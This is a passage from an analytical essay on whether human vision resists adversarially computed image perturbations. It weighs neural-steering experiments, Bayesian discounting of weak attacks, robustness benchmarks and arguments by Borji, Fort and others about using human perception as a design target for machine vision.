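The method worked, though less well than the model predicted. The sites' responses typically shifted in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations of their normal responses to pictures, about 2.6 times as much as the unintended side effects. At one site, fifty ordinary pictures had produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and the changed versions averaged 514. The researchers could barely see most of the changes. In another test, they showed sequences of pictures that imitated how the eyes move around a scene, and the resulting activity across sites formed a recognisable MIT logo.

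In a simulation, the researchers replaced the monkey with units taken from the model itself, so the model's structure was exactly right. They then fitted the model to those units' responses to pictures, as they had done with the real monkeys. Even with about as many pictures as ImageNet contains, the attack was only a fifth as precise as predicted. An attacker with a correct general theory of the visual cortex could still do much worse than expected because of errors in fitting it to a particular brain.

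The model also predicted that no single pattern would work on every picture. A fixed change, added to many different photographs, produced no net effect in the intended direction. If the prediction holds for people, an attacker has to know each picture in advance and compute a separate pattern for it.

An image change that strongly affects neurons may not alter what a person sees. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues suggest that many different states of the inferior temporal cortex may correspond to similar perceptions, which would explain how a barely visible change could push activity at a recording site far outside its usual range. They recorded from about ten sites in a region with roughly ten million neurons and left the effect on perception for future work.

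Other researchers have tested which models can be used to steer neurons. Prince (2025) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained version as models of the macaque inferior temporal cortex. Both predicted responses to natural pictures about equally well, but they differed substantially when the researchers used each to design pictures that should drive neurons to particular levels of activity. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, an abstract from the same group, describes the differences as dramatic. Reznik and colleagues report that a later paper by Prince, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neurons.

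*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) suggests why a model that fits brain data well can still mislead an attacker. An imperceptible change to a picture can make a brain region's predicted response drop from strong to weak in a model built on an ordinary network, but the same change makes little difference in a model built on a more robust one. An attacker who trusted the first model would pick changes that affect only the model's predictions. A published model's accuracy on natural pictures is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it would be if an attacker used it.

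The data for such models are growing quickly. The 2020 attack relied on 22 neurons from one monkey, while *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) describes recordings from five macaques in three visual areas. The researchers combined these recordings with ten different networks, again fitting the models overnight and testing them afterwards. These methods still need electrodes in the brain, which no attacker could place in an unwilling person. But the faces that Yuan and colleagues computed from one monkey's neurons also misled some people who had no electrodes, so an attacker may be able to learn something useful about human vision from other primates.

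## The argument for discounting human robustness, premise by premise

Someone who applies Kerckhoffs's principle to human vision might argue as follows.

1. Only resistance to fully informed attackers shows that a system is robust.
2. The evidence that people are robust comes from less informed attackers.
3. So this evidence does not show that people would resist a fully informed attacker.
4. So people are probably not robust.

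Statement 3 follows from the two premises. If only one kind of test can show robustness, and people have never faced it, then their results on other tests don't show that they are robust. Statement 4 does not follow, because a gap in the evidence for a claim is not evidence against it. If only cyclists have crossed a bridge, nobody has shown that it can carry a lorry, but that is no reason to expect it to collapse under one. Statement 4 needs a further premise, such as that most systems fail once attackers understand them.

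The argument also needs a perturbation budget. If the original label counts as correct, people are clearly not robust to changes as large as those Gaziv and colleagues used, and we don't need Kerckhoffs's principle to show it. The argument matters for smaller changes, which have caused people to make few mistakes so far.

### Measured error as a lower bound

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a network's adversarial risk as its average loss when every picture undergoes the worst change within the budget. The definition does not mention what any attacker knows. For a person, let e(x + δ) be the chance of a wrong answer to picture x after the change δ. The person's vulnerability is then

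V(ε) = average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of e(x + δ) ]

An attacker with knowledge K can use only some methods of choosing δ. Call this set of methods A(K). The most error the attacker can cause is

M(ε, K) = max over f in A(K) of [ average over x of e(x + f(x)) ]

where f(x) is the change that method f picks for x, never larger than ε. If the attacker learns more, so that K grows to K′, every old method remains available, because the attacker can ignore the new knowledge. The maximum over a larger set can't be smaller, and no method can do more damage than the worst change for each picture. Therefore

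M(ε, K) ≤ M(ε, K′) ≤ V(ε)

An experimenter tries only a few of the methods in A(K), so the error they measure is at most M(ε, K), apart from sampling error. Measured human error is therefore a lower bound on human vulnerability. A better-informed attacker may raise the bound. If they use their knowledge badly, they may cause fewer mistakes than earlier attackers did, but the earlier bound still holds.

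Uesato and colleagues call the gap between true and measured risk a system's obscurity to a particular attacker, and they found both very large and very small gaps. They found one large gap in a defense that cleans each picture with a trained denoiser before classifying it. The defense had won a competition in which it performed well against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know which defense they faced. Against a transfer attack that changed colour values by at most 2 of 255 levels, it still classified 75 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. Uesato and colleagues then attacked the denoiser and classifier as a single network, using projected gradient descent, and reduced accuracy to 0.

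An adversarially trained network showed hardly any gap between two very different attacks on small colour photographs. It scored 47 percent under an attack that used gradients and 51 percent under one that did not. Only 0.2 percent of the pictures withstood the gradient-based attack but not the other. When two such different attacks find almost the same weaknesses, that is some reason to think they have found most of them.

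Attacks on people look more like the denoiser's transfer test. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether an attack would approach the true worst case if the attacker had unlimited computing time. Transfer attacks usually would not, because even a perfect adversarial example for the guide network may leave the target unaffected. The measured effects of attacks on people also have not converged. Changes computed on ordinary networks had small effects, and changes computed on better guide networks had large ones, so the lower bound on the worst-case effect has risen as attackers learned more.

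### The size of the discount

Bayes's rule turns the quality of a test into a degree of belief. Let r be the probability, before the test, that an observer is robust at some budget. Let d be the chance that the attack would expose a vulnerable observer. If a robust observer is certain to survive, then

P(robust, given survival) = r / [ r + (1 − r)(1 − d) ]

With even prior odds, surviving an attack with d = 10 percent raises the probability of robustness from 50 percent to only about 53 percent, while surviving one with d = 90 percent raises it to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91 percent. The stronger test therefore adds about 41 percentage points, 38 more than the weaker one.

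The answer also depends on the prior. The lowest prior in this table is 2 in 32, the share of re-evaluated defenses whose claims held up.

| Probability of robustness before the test | After surviving, if d = 10% | If d = 50% | If d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 7% | 12% | 40% |
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% |
| 80% | 82% | 89% | 98% |

Every entry is higher than the prior in its row. Surviving a poor test can be almost no evidence of robustness, but it is never evidence against it. Someone who concludes statement 4, that people are probably not robust, must therefore have started with a low prior or have other evidence. The record of broken defenses could justify a low prior only if evolved vision belongs with the defenses that engineers added to fragile networks, which is doubtful.

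Many weak tests can add up to a strong one if they are independent. In that case, 22 tests with d = 10 percent would also raise even odds to 91 percent. If each of 100 earlier attacks had independently had a 10 percent chance of exposing the denoiser's weakness, surviving them all would have raised even odds to 99.997 percent. Yet a white-box attack brought its accuracy to 0. The earlier attacks shared a blind spot, since none of their designers knew about the denoiser. Attacks on people probably share one too, because nearly all of them start from artificial networks trained on labelled photographs.

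### How likely the attacks were to find a weakness

The value of d for human experiments is unknown, but it clearly varies between them. *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) seems at first to provide good evidence that people are robust. In the experiment, 14 people saw pictures of faces and objects for 300 milliseconds each while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Two attacks on a single network, VGG19, had altered some of the pictures by up to 48 levels so that the network answered "gibbon". People pressed a button if a picture belonged to the same broad category, animate or inanimate, as the one before. They were right 97.5 percent of the time with unaltered pictures, 97.7 and 96.6 percent with the two attacks, and 99.2 percent with random noise. The differences were not statistically significant.

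This test could hardly have failed. Half of the pictures showed human or animal faces, so someone who saw a gibbon instead of a human face would still have pressed the right button. One of the attacks also stopped as soon as VGG19 gave the intended answer, which left no margin for transfer to anything else.

In the brain recordings, activity in the visual cortex differed slightly between the kinds of noise, although people's answers did not. Han and colleagues suggest that a later stage of the visual pathway may correct for the noise. That would be real robustness, but the experiment did not test for such a stage, and many differences in brain activity have no effect on what people report.

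An attack computed on the wrong kind of network can easily mislead an evaluator. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that changes computed on convolutional networks caused few errors in vision transformers, a kind of self-attention network, while changes transferred well between networks of similar structure. An evaluator who computed attacks only on convolutional networks might have concluded that transformers were robust. But *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that white-box attacks on transformers are "extremely effective", with budgets of about 8 levels for small pictures and 16 for ImageNet photographs.

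Transformers and convolutional networks are much closer to each other than either is to a brain, since both are artificial networks trained on similar labelled pictures. If changing the architecture is enough to defeat many transfer attacks, people would probably resist attacks computed on ordinary networks whether or not human perception is robust. So d is probably low for those attacks.

It should be higher for adversarially trained guides. In earlier experiments that Reznik and colleagues describe, people saw pictures made so that an ordinary and an adversarially trained network disagreed, and they tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. Attacks from such guides also change people's answers at large budgets, so their failure at a smaller budget is more informative than the failure of an attack that has never worked. That failure still isn't decisive, because these attacks may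 use part of the budget on features that people ignore, which matters more when the budget is small.

### Whether only fully informed attacks count

One objection to premise 1 is that it confuses a rule for designers with a rule of evidence. Kerckhoffs was advising people who had to choose a cipher. It made sense for them to assume the worst, because trusting a weak system could lose them a battle, while rejecting a sound one only meant looking for another. Someone estimating how robust people are has no similar reason to lean towards pessimism. Shannon defended his assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe", which is a reason to design around it but doesn't show that it is true.

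The reply is that robustness here is a claim about the worst change within a budget, so evidence for it has to come from a search that would probably have found a bad change if one existed. This holds even when there is no enemy and nothing is at stake. Carlini and colleagues gave this reason when they extended the rule to comparisons of people and machines. The reply supports a weaker premise than premise 1, namely that surviving an attack is evidence of robustness to the extent that the attack would have exposed a vulnerable system. This weaker premise is enough to justify a discount, but unlike premise 1, it gives uninformed attacks some weight.

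Premise 1 is also too strong because an attack is not the only way to show robustness. A mathematical proof can establish that no change below a certain size alters a network's answer. Evaluators can also sometimes judge in advance whether a test is good. Uesato and colleagues predicted from the design of several defenses that the original tests had missed weaknesses, but that the tests of the adversarially trained network had not. Their own attacks confirmed each prediction. Neither method currently helps much with people, because a proof needs a formula for the person's answers, and the same kind of judgment suggests that the human tests were weak.

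Another objection is that resistance to uninformed attackers is valuable in itself. Standard perturbations, such as those Elsayed and colleagues computed, transfer readily between many networks but have little effect on people. Most attackers have no better access to the brain than these researchers had, so for now this resistance protects people in practice.

A claim limited to such attacks does not need to be discounted, but writers often drop the limit. Google DeepMind (2024), describing experiments in which people had unlimited time, wrote that human vision "is not as susceptible to adversarial perturbations as is machine vision". It explained that machines no longer identify the original object in the altered pictures, while people still see it clearly. That is true of those pictures, but the attack was made using guides that resemble other networks much more than they resemble people,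 so the result does not support a general claim about human and machine vision.

The claim that people would resist an attacker who had read the parameters of their brains is meaningful even if no experiment could confirm it. A sceptic might call premise 1 unreasonable because nobody can read the parameters of a living brain, so people could never pass the test it demands. But V(ε) depends on how people would answer the pictures within the budget, whatever any attacker knows, and the number of those pictures is finite. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and if each can move by up to 2 levels in either direction, there are at most 5¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ altered versions, a number with more than 105,000 digits. Nobody could show people more than a tiny fraction of them, but there is still a fact about whether they include pictures that would mislead most people.

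Experiments can also refute the claim even if they can't confirm it, since one successful attack within the budget is enough. Networks are in a similar position. Uesato and colleagues point out that the exact adversarial risk takes too much computation to calculate, even for someone who has every parameter, so a white-box attack also gives only a lower bound. Full access makes it much more likely that this bound is close to the true risk. If nobody can get that access to people, the test is still necessary, and claims about human robustness have to stay more tentative than claims about networks.

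### Deceivers who needed no gradient

Premise 2 is true of laboratory attacks, but other attackers have been testing vision for much longer. Birds eat the moths they notice and the rest breed, so over many generations moths become harder to see. Harmless hoverflies have evolved the yellow and black stripes of wasps. Conjurors test tricks on one audience after another and keep the versions that work. These searches rely on the target's responses, without gradients or an understanding of the brain. If they had failed to find serious weaknesses, that might be better evidence of robustness than any laboratory experiment.

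Searches can be powerful without access to gradients. Uesato and colleagues used one that adds a random pattern to a picture, subtracts the same pattern from the original, and compares the network's scores for the two results. Averaging over many patterns gives an estimate of the gradient. This attack reduced the accuracy of one defense from 75 to about 10 percent, and of another, which compressed each picture before classifying it, from 15 percent to 0. Reznik and colleagues made the pictures on which their classifiers disagreed with a method closer to natural selection, which used only the networks' outputs. Each generation had 22 candidates, and the program drew the next generation from around the best of them, for up to 500 generations.

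These searches have found weaknesses in vision. Countershaded animals, which are dark above and pale below, look flatter than they are because their colouring cancels the shading produced by light from above. Other animals have bold patches that break up their outline. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their computed changes to pictures often disrupted the edges of objects, created false edges from texture, or exploited dark regions where a small change is easier to see. They ran no controlled test of this, but camouflage and a computed attack may rely on some of the same features of vision.

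A magician who pretends to pass a coin from one hand to the other, and then looks at the empty hand, exploits the spectators' attention and expectations. They may be sure they saw the coin change hands when it did not, even though they came to watch someone deceive them.

These cases show that people make exploitable mistakes when the deceiver is free to change anything, but they provide little evidence about whether people are robust to small changes. A moth can change the colour of its entire wing, so there was no selection pressure for the smallest change that works. Conjurors control what the audience sees from one moment to the next, and until recently no one could alter 150,000 colour values by two levels each. The lack of traditional tricks that use tiny changes is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

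Camouflage is also limited as evidence about people because most of it evolved to deceive other animals. When a moth that evolved to deceive birds also deceives a person, the deception has transferred from one target to another. This suggests that many visual systems share some weaknesses, but it does not amount to a long search for weaknesses specific to humans.

The random-pattern search would be very slow on people because their answers are noisy. Suppose the best change of length 30 would raise the chance of a wrong answer by 50 percentage points, and effects grow in proportion to the change. A random pattern of the same length would typically shift that chance by only 50/√150,528, or about 0.13 points. Since a single answer is either right or wrong, finding a useful gradient this way would take billions of pairs of trials.

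The attacker could use far fewer trials by searching fewer directions. Reznik and colleagues' program adjusted 130 numbers that an image generator turned into a picture, rather than adjusting individual pixels. If some change within 130 well-chosen directions could also have a 50-point effect, several thousand pairs of trials might be enough. But the attacker would have to know which directions to search and would miss any weakness that lay elsewhere, so people are protected from this kind of attack partly because attackers don't know where to look.

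### Borji's case that human vision is more robust

Borji's 2022 essay disputes the suggestion that visual illusions make people no more robust than networks. He accepts that human vision fails under extreme rotation, scaling or blur, but considers it much more robust than artificial systems, especially at recognising objects. He lists weaknesses that networks had at the time, such as sensitivity to blur, fog and noise, and trouble with small objects or objects in unfamiliar surroundings. Networks trained on one kind of noise also did badly on another.

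Kerckhoffs's principle has no bearing on this part of his case. Fog isn't tailored to a particular viewer's weaknesses, so researchers can show the same foggy pictures to people and networks and count the mistakes without knowing how either works. The argument for discounting human robustness concerns only carefully computed changes, and a person can be very robust to fog but still vulnerable to those.

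Borji's point that illusions take much more effort to make than adversarial examples is less convincing, because people who make illusions have no gradient to follow. Uesato and colleagues found that searching without gradients took a lot of computation against one defense, but that defense was still fragile. So although the difference in effort is good evidence about present dangers, it is poor evidence about V(ε).

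He also argues that human vision evolved to avoid deadly mistakes, giving up a negligible amount of accuracy over a tiny part of visual space in exchange for immense robustness. On this view, illusions are a minor drawback, like being unable to tell the exact temperature of water with a finger, which people rarely need to do. This is plausible for the scenes our ancestors encountered, but a tiny part of the space of pictures can still lie very close to every ordinary picture. Adversarial examples for networks are so rare that random noise seldom produces them, yet Szegedy and colleagues found one near every picture they tried. Natural selection could remove errors that animals made, but it could not act on changes to images that hardly ever occur until someone computes them.

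Finally, Borji points out that different illusions exploit different functions of the brain, such as processing motion or grouping shapes. Artificial systems are simpler and do fewer things, and he suspects that they will become vulnerable to more adversarial examples as they grow more complicated. If he is right, that is a reason to expect more weaknesses in the brain, which is more complicated still.

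Borji has doubts about Elsayed and colleagues' experiment too. He thinks the effects were small, wants further controls for ordinary distortions such as blur, and notes that later studies disagreed about how much people and networks see the same things in adversarial images. These doubts weaken the evidence that people are vulnerable, but they don't add evidence that people are robust. If blur explained the whole effect, the experiment's lower bound on human vulnerability would fall towards zero, which is compatible with any degree of vulnerability.

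He proposes plotting accuracy against the size of the change over a wide range, instead of testing a single small budget. That would be a better comparison, and he expects the human curve to lie above the network curve. But a curve measured with weak attacks gives only an upper bound on human accuracy at each size. Better-informed attacks could lower the human curve, probably by more than they would lower the curve for a network already tested with white-box attacks.

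### Why unhurried viewers resisted

Elsayed and colleagues thought that unhurried viewers might have resisted the attack because feedback connections protected them, or because an attack made with guides that lacked such connections failed to transfer. Both explanations predict the result about equally well, so d in Bayes's rule was close to zero and the result gives almost no reason to prefer either one.

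A demonstration in their supplement suggests that more time does not make people immune. They altered a photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog to make it look more like one. The effect was visible even on a long look, and a change of only 8 levels had some effect. The resemblance weakened when they used fewer guide networks or removed the model retina, as the failed-transfer explanation would predict. But they chose the picture because it was a borderline case, never used it in the experiment, and left readers to judge the effect.

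Gaziv and colleagues' results are stronger evidence for failed transfer. Their changes were about as large as Elsayed and colleagues', yet most viewers no longer chose the original category, and showing the images somewhat longer made little difference. So at least part of people's apparent resistance in 2018 probably came from poor guides.

The results also count against Elsayed and colleagues' explanation for failed transfer, which was that the guides lacked feedback connections. Gaziv and colleagues' guide, a ResNet-50, lacked them too, yet its attacks transferred. It had been trained on attacked images, unlike the ordinary ResNet-50, whose attacks barely affected people. The training of the earlier guides may therefore have been a bigger obstacle than their architecture.

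None of this rules out real robustness at smaller budgets. Feedback connections could protect unhurried viewers from a change of 2 levels and still fail against one of 20. Veerabadran and colleagues' unhurried participants showed a slight bias at 2 levels when comparing two pictures, but they rarely misnamed an object when they saw only one. For changes that small, the two explanations are still about as hard to tell apart as they were in 2018.

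## What the argument means for human robustness as a design target

Engineers who want robust machines often point to human vision, which they can use in three ways. Some treat it as an existence proof, arguing that robust vision can be built because people already have it. Others treat it as a score to match, so that a network succeeds once it withstands attacks as well as people do. It can also serve as a specification, so that a machine succeeds if it sees in a picture what people see. The lack of tests of human vision by informed attackers badly weakens the existence proof and makes the score hard to interpret, but it hardly affects the specification.

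### What an existence proof would need

Brains recognise objects, so researchers expected that a program could too, even before anyone had a working one. Elsayed and colleagues apply the same reasoning to security. If researchers were certain that the brain withstands some kind of adversarial example, that would be "an existence proof for a similar mechanism in machine learning security". If they knew that adversarial examples can fool the brain, they should perhaps turn from robust networks to "designing systems that are secure despite including non-robust machine learning components". For instance, a car might check a map before driving through a junction where its camera detects no stop sign.

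The first of these statements covers only the attacks that the brain is known to resist. So far, these have mostly been small changes to images, computed on ordinary networks without measurements of the viewers' brains. Human resistance proves that some system can withstand such changes, but engineers already had machines that could. Vision transformers withstand many changes computed on convolutional networks, although white-box attacks defeat them. Engineers want a system that withstands an attacker who has its parameters, and nobody has shown that the brain is one.

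Human vision might still prove a more useful point, that a system can be robust without becoming less accurate. Machine vision has not achieved this. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, the most robust network labelled 93.6 percent correctly, against 99.5 percent for the best ordinary network. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture, but the robust CIFAR-10 networks were still 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average than ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture.

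The networks in Bunzel's comparison lost accuracy when they were made to withstand white-box attacks. People seem to avoid this trade-off, since they recognise everyday objects very well and also ignore the changes that fool ordinary networks, but they have never faced white-box attacks. An ordinary network would also look both accurate and robust if it had been tested only against badly matched transfer attacks.

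At large budgets, the evidence about people already points the other way. Most viewers abandoned the original category under the changes of Euclidean length 30 that Gaziv and colleagues computed, so human vision can't be an existence proof for robustness at that size. It doesn't follow that engineers should give up on robust networks. Pocket calculators do arithmetic that people can't do in their heads, and a machine might likewise resist attacks that fool people. For handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues tested a network whose robustness came with a mathematical proof, which is an existence proof that owes nothing to the brain. (That network also kept its answer when people agreed that the digit had changed, so it is not obviously what engineers should want.)

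### A score measured on somebody else's attack

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) quantified human performance in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used CIFAR-10 and allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 of 255 levels. Their best network kept 73.71 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The better of the two defenses that held up in 2018 kept 47 percent with the same limit on changes.

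To see how much further networks could go, they trained many networks of different sizes on different numbers of computer-generated pictures and fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. A larger network reduces the first term and more pictures reduce the second, but E remains however large both become. The researchers also modelled how the quality of the generated pictures affects the loss. They predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent even with unlimited pictures as good as real ones. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their best network needed a little more than 10²¹ operations.

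The figure for human performance comes from a very small study. AutoAttack had fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of those 2,629 and got about 64 percent right on average. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of the other 7,371 right, as the network had, which gives

(7,371 + 0.637 × 2,629) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46 percent

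The attack was computed on the network, so these pictures exploit the network's weaknesses and may miss those of people. Bartoldson and colleagues warn in a footnote that the figures do not represent how people would perform under an attack aimed at them. In the terms used for earlier experiments, this was a transfer attack on people with an adversarially trained guide network.

GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, got 44.12 percent of the same 2,629 pictures right. With the same assumption about the rest, its score rises to 85.31 percent.

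| Who was tested | System that the attack was computed on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The best network | The same network | 73.71% |
| GPT-4 | The best network | 85.31% |
| Three people | The best network | 90.46% |

GPT-4 scored higher in this table than a network trained specifically to resist such attacks because GPT-4 was not the target, so few researchers would conclude that it is more robust. People were not the target either, so their lead of almost 17 points over the best network doesn't measure how much more robust they are. It would be fairer to compare people with a second adversarially trained network that is shown the same altered pictures. That network would probably score above 73.71 percent, because it was not the target either.

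Some other features of the study raise the human figure, and others lower it. The assumption that people would get all 7,371 remaining pictures right can only raise it. But some of the 2,629 pictures were hard to begin with, and people made mistakes even on the unaltered versions. Their accuracy was 25 percent lower on the altered versions, though some of that difference may have come from practice, since everyone labelled the altered pictures first.

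Bartoldson and colleagues noticed that the predicted ceiling for networks and the estimate for people were both close to 90 percent. They attribute the match to "invalid images", which no longer show the object named by their original label. If a tenth of the images are invalid, no system that sees as people do can score much above 90 percent. In 39 percent of the 727 invalid images they counted, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made the image look like a different object.

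This explanation is plausible, but the close match could also be partly a coincidence. The human score depends on the network that guided the attack. A better network might find changes that mislead people more often, which would lower the score even though people had not changed. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is even less stable because the predicted curve is almost flat near its ceiling. If the human score were a few points lower, the computing needed to match it could fall by a very large factor.

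Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test, which raises the network's score to 79.49 percent and people's to 96.46 percent. The new test is fairer to networks, because they no longer lose points for classifying an image as people do. But it is no better as a test of people, whose score rises mainly because the researchers removed images that people had got wrong. A similar circularity arises whenever human labels define the right answer.

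For an engineer, the 90 percent is best read as a rough upper limit on how well people would do against an attacker who knew how their vision works. If the true figure were 74 percent, the best network would already be as robust as people at this budget. The experiment doesn't point to 74 percent in particular, but it doesn't rule it out. But learning that people are easier to fool would not make any network safer. A bank that reads cheques by camera needs to know how many forgeries would get through, whether or not a human clerk would have caught them.

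### Where the best networks stand in 2026

The 2024 network is still at or near the top of *RobustBench*, the public ranking by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. The ranking lists the best known robust accuracy of each network, whichever attack produced it.

Bartoldson and colleagues' network ranks first on the CIFAR-10 list, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. An ordinary network on the same list gets 94.78 percent of unaltered pictures right and none of the attacked ones. On the larger ImageNet photographs, where the attacker may change each colour value by only 4 levels, the best network listed gets 59.68 percent of the attacked pictures right.

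Which network ranks first depends on the attack used to test it. Bunzel reports 75.28 percent accuracy under AutoAttack for a modified network called MeanSparse, which would put it first. Croce and colleagues list what appears to be the same network at 73.10 percent, which is low enough to lose first place. The lower figure probably comes from a stronger attack, since they want the best known value and invite other researchers to submit adaptive attacks.

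Bunzel took 98 CIFAR-10 networks from the ranking for this budget, and none dates from after 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting networks. The best listed score has risen from 47 percent in 2018 to about 74 percent. All of those figures come from white-box attacks, and no one has obtained a figure for people under that condition.

### Human judgment as a specification

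Some computer vision systems are meant to match human perception. For example, a program that describes photographs to blind users should report what a sighted person would notice. If somebody alters a photograph of a dog until nearly everyone sees a cat, the program should describe a cat. Neither evidence that attackers can fool people nor a complete list of the brain's connection strengths would count against using human judgment as the standard for such a program.

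Other machines have to give correct answers. A program that looks for fractures in X-rays, for example, should find even those that radiologists miss. For such a machine, human judgments are useful evidence of the correct answer, but they don't define it. Weaknesses in human vision matter because they can cause errors in the training labels.

Where human judgment is the specification, engineers might hope that a robust network will also agree with people. The two properties are different. Let f(x) be the network's answer to picture x and H(x) the answer that most people give. Then

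- the network is stable near photographs if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every photograph x and every change δ within the budget;
- the network agrees with people if f(x) = H(x) for every picture that people can label.

A program that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly stable but useless. A program that gives the same answers as people on every picture is exactly as stable as people are, which may not be very stable. Adversarial training rewards a network for correct and stable answers close to the training photographs, but doesn't directly guide its answers on pictures further away.

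Reznik and colleagues tested how often networks and people agreed on images that made two robust networks disagree. The four networks targeted by these images matched people's choices only about half the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them about 86 percent of the time. The four networks had to average 50 percent, but any one of them could have done much better. In a simulation where one network's predictions correctly described people's choices, that network scored between 85.5 and 87.9 percent.

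Ambiguous pictures don't explain the result. When all ten people who saw a picture chose the same label, the four networks still matched them only 45.3 to 54.5 percent of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks matched 48.0 to 52.6 percent of their answers, while the majority view of other people matched about 93 percent.

More robust networks did not agree with people more often. On pictures made to target other networks, ResNet-101 matched people's choices more often than Swin-L did, although ResNet-101 was the least robust of the four networks (42.2 percent accuracy under AutoAttack) and Swin-L was the most robust (62.3 percent). Among 17 further networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relationship between agreement with people and accuracy under attack. Seventeen networks are too few to rule out a weak relationship, and all of them ranked fairly high. In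 earlier experiments with smaller pictures, when adversarially trained and ordinary networks disagreed, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training may therefore bring a network's choices closer to people's at first, while further gains in robust accuracy add little.

A network can also be robust to computed changes but fragile in ways that people are not. Croce and colleagues report that when heavy fog was added to CIFAR-10 pictures, an ordinary network got 74.4 percent right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0 and 38.8 percent. They add that adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of damage to a picture. A high robustness ranking therefore doesn't show that a machine sees as people do, so an engineer who wants one that does has to test it against people's answers.

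### The case for matching human vision everywhere

Stanislav Fort, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that human vision is the function machines should match. People can't write this function down, so engineers teach it to networks with labelled examples. This works very well on ordinary pictures, even with a lot of random noise added. Adversarial examples show where the network learned something else. Fort thinks adversarial training can only correct these errors one by one, and that large pictures with many possible labels have far too many to fix this way.

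He also considers the objection that an attacker with full access to a brain could compute small changes that fool people. He disagrees, and thinks that in general no small change would make a person mistake a cat for a rocket, except when the person sees the image very briefly. His main evidence is that attacks computed on one network often fool other networks but not people, which suggests to him that people and machines see in fundamentally different ways.

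That evidence supports the claim that networks share weaknesses people lack, but it doesn't show that people have none. Attacks computed on networks would miss any weaknesses that only people have. Fort's claim also needs to specify a perturbation budget, because it fails at the one Gaziv and colleagues used. Fort could be right at the budgets that usually defeat ordinary networks, where nobody has shown a similar effect on people.

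With two physicists at Stanford, Fort later turned the idea of a mismatch into a measurement. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was at least 90 percent confident that it saw a cat. They then estimated in how many independent directions the samples varied, using the participation ratio

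d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. If all the variation lies along one line, d is 1. If it is spread equally over all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture, d is 3,072.

The dimension d was about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 10 for real photographs of a class, or about 20 by a second estimate. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because the volume of a region usually grows exponentially with its dimension. The network classifies vastly more pictures as cats than people do, including many that look like noise.

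They propose that this is why adversarial examples exist. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to every picture, so a photograph of a dog is never far from something the network classifies as a cat. In a simplified model where the regions are ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random picture to a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises to the maximum. Changing every colour value by 8 levels gives a squared length of only about 3, so the model illustrates the trend but doesn't explain why changes this small are enough. The researchers also examined 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy. Even in the most robust networks, the dimension remained far from the figure for photographs. The samples began to make sense to people only in the few classes with the lowest dimensions.

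The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison between networks because the two figures were obtained differently. Salvatore and colleagues used full access to the networks to search for anything a network would accept, but for people they measured only ordinary photographs. Nobody has started from noise and searched for every picture that people would confidently call a cat, and such a search would again require a gradient for human vision. People also accept drawings of cats, and photographs of cats with faint noise in any direction, so the human region is certainly larger than the set of photographs. The participation ratio gives little weight to directions in which pictures vary only slightly, so including faint noise alone would not close the gap between the two figures. Nobody knows whether the human region has distant parts that haven't been found.

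Salvatore and colleagues write that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, then add a narrower claim, "or at least the perturbations that fool neural networks do not fool humans". The narrower claim is well supported for ordinary networks but fails for some adversarially trained ones, as Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive images show.

### Copying human perception into software

Suppose engineers build a program that gives the same answers as people to every picture. An attacker who obtains the file containing its parameters can compute gradients, try millions of altered pictures overnight and show the target only the one that works. If human vision has been safe partly because nobody could do this to a brain, the program loses that safety once it leaks or goes on sale. Its copies are also identical, so they lack whatever protection people get from differing from one another.

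The reply is that real robustness would survive the copying. A person's vulnerability V(ε) is the damage done by the worst change within the budget, and it depends only on how the person would answer each picture. A perfect copy gives the same answers, so it has the same V(ε). Copying changes what the attacker knows, K, and therefore the damage the attacker can find, M(ε, K). That damage can rise towards V(ε) but never above it. If Fort is right that harmful small changes don't exist for people, an attacker with the file would find none.

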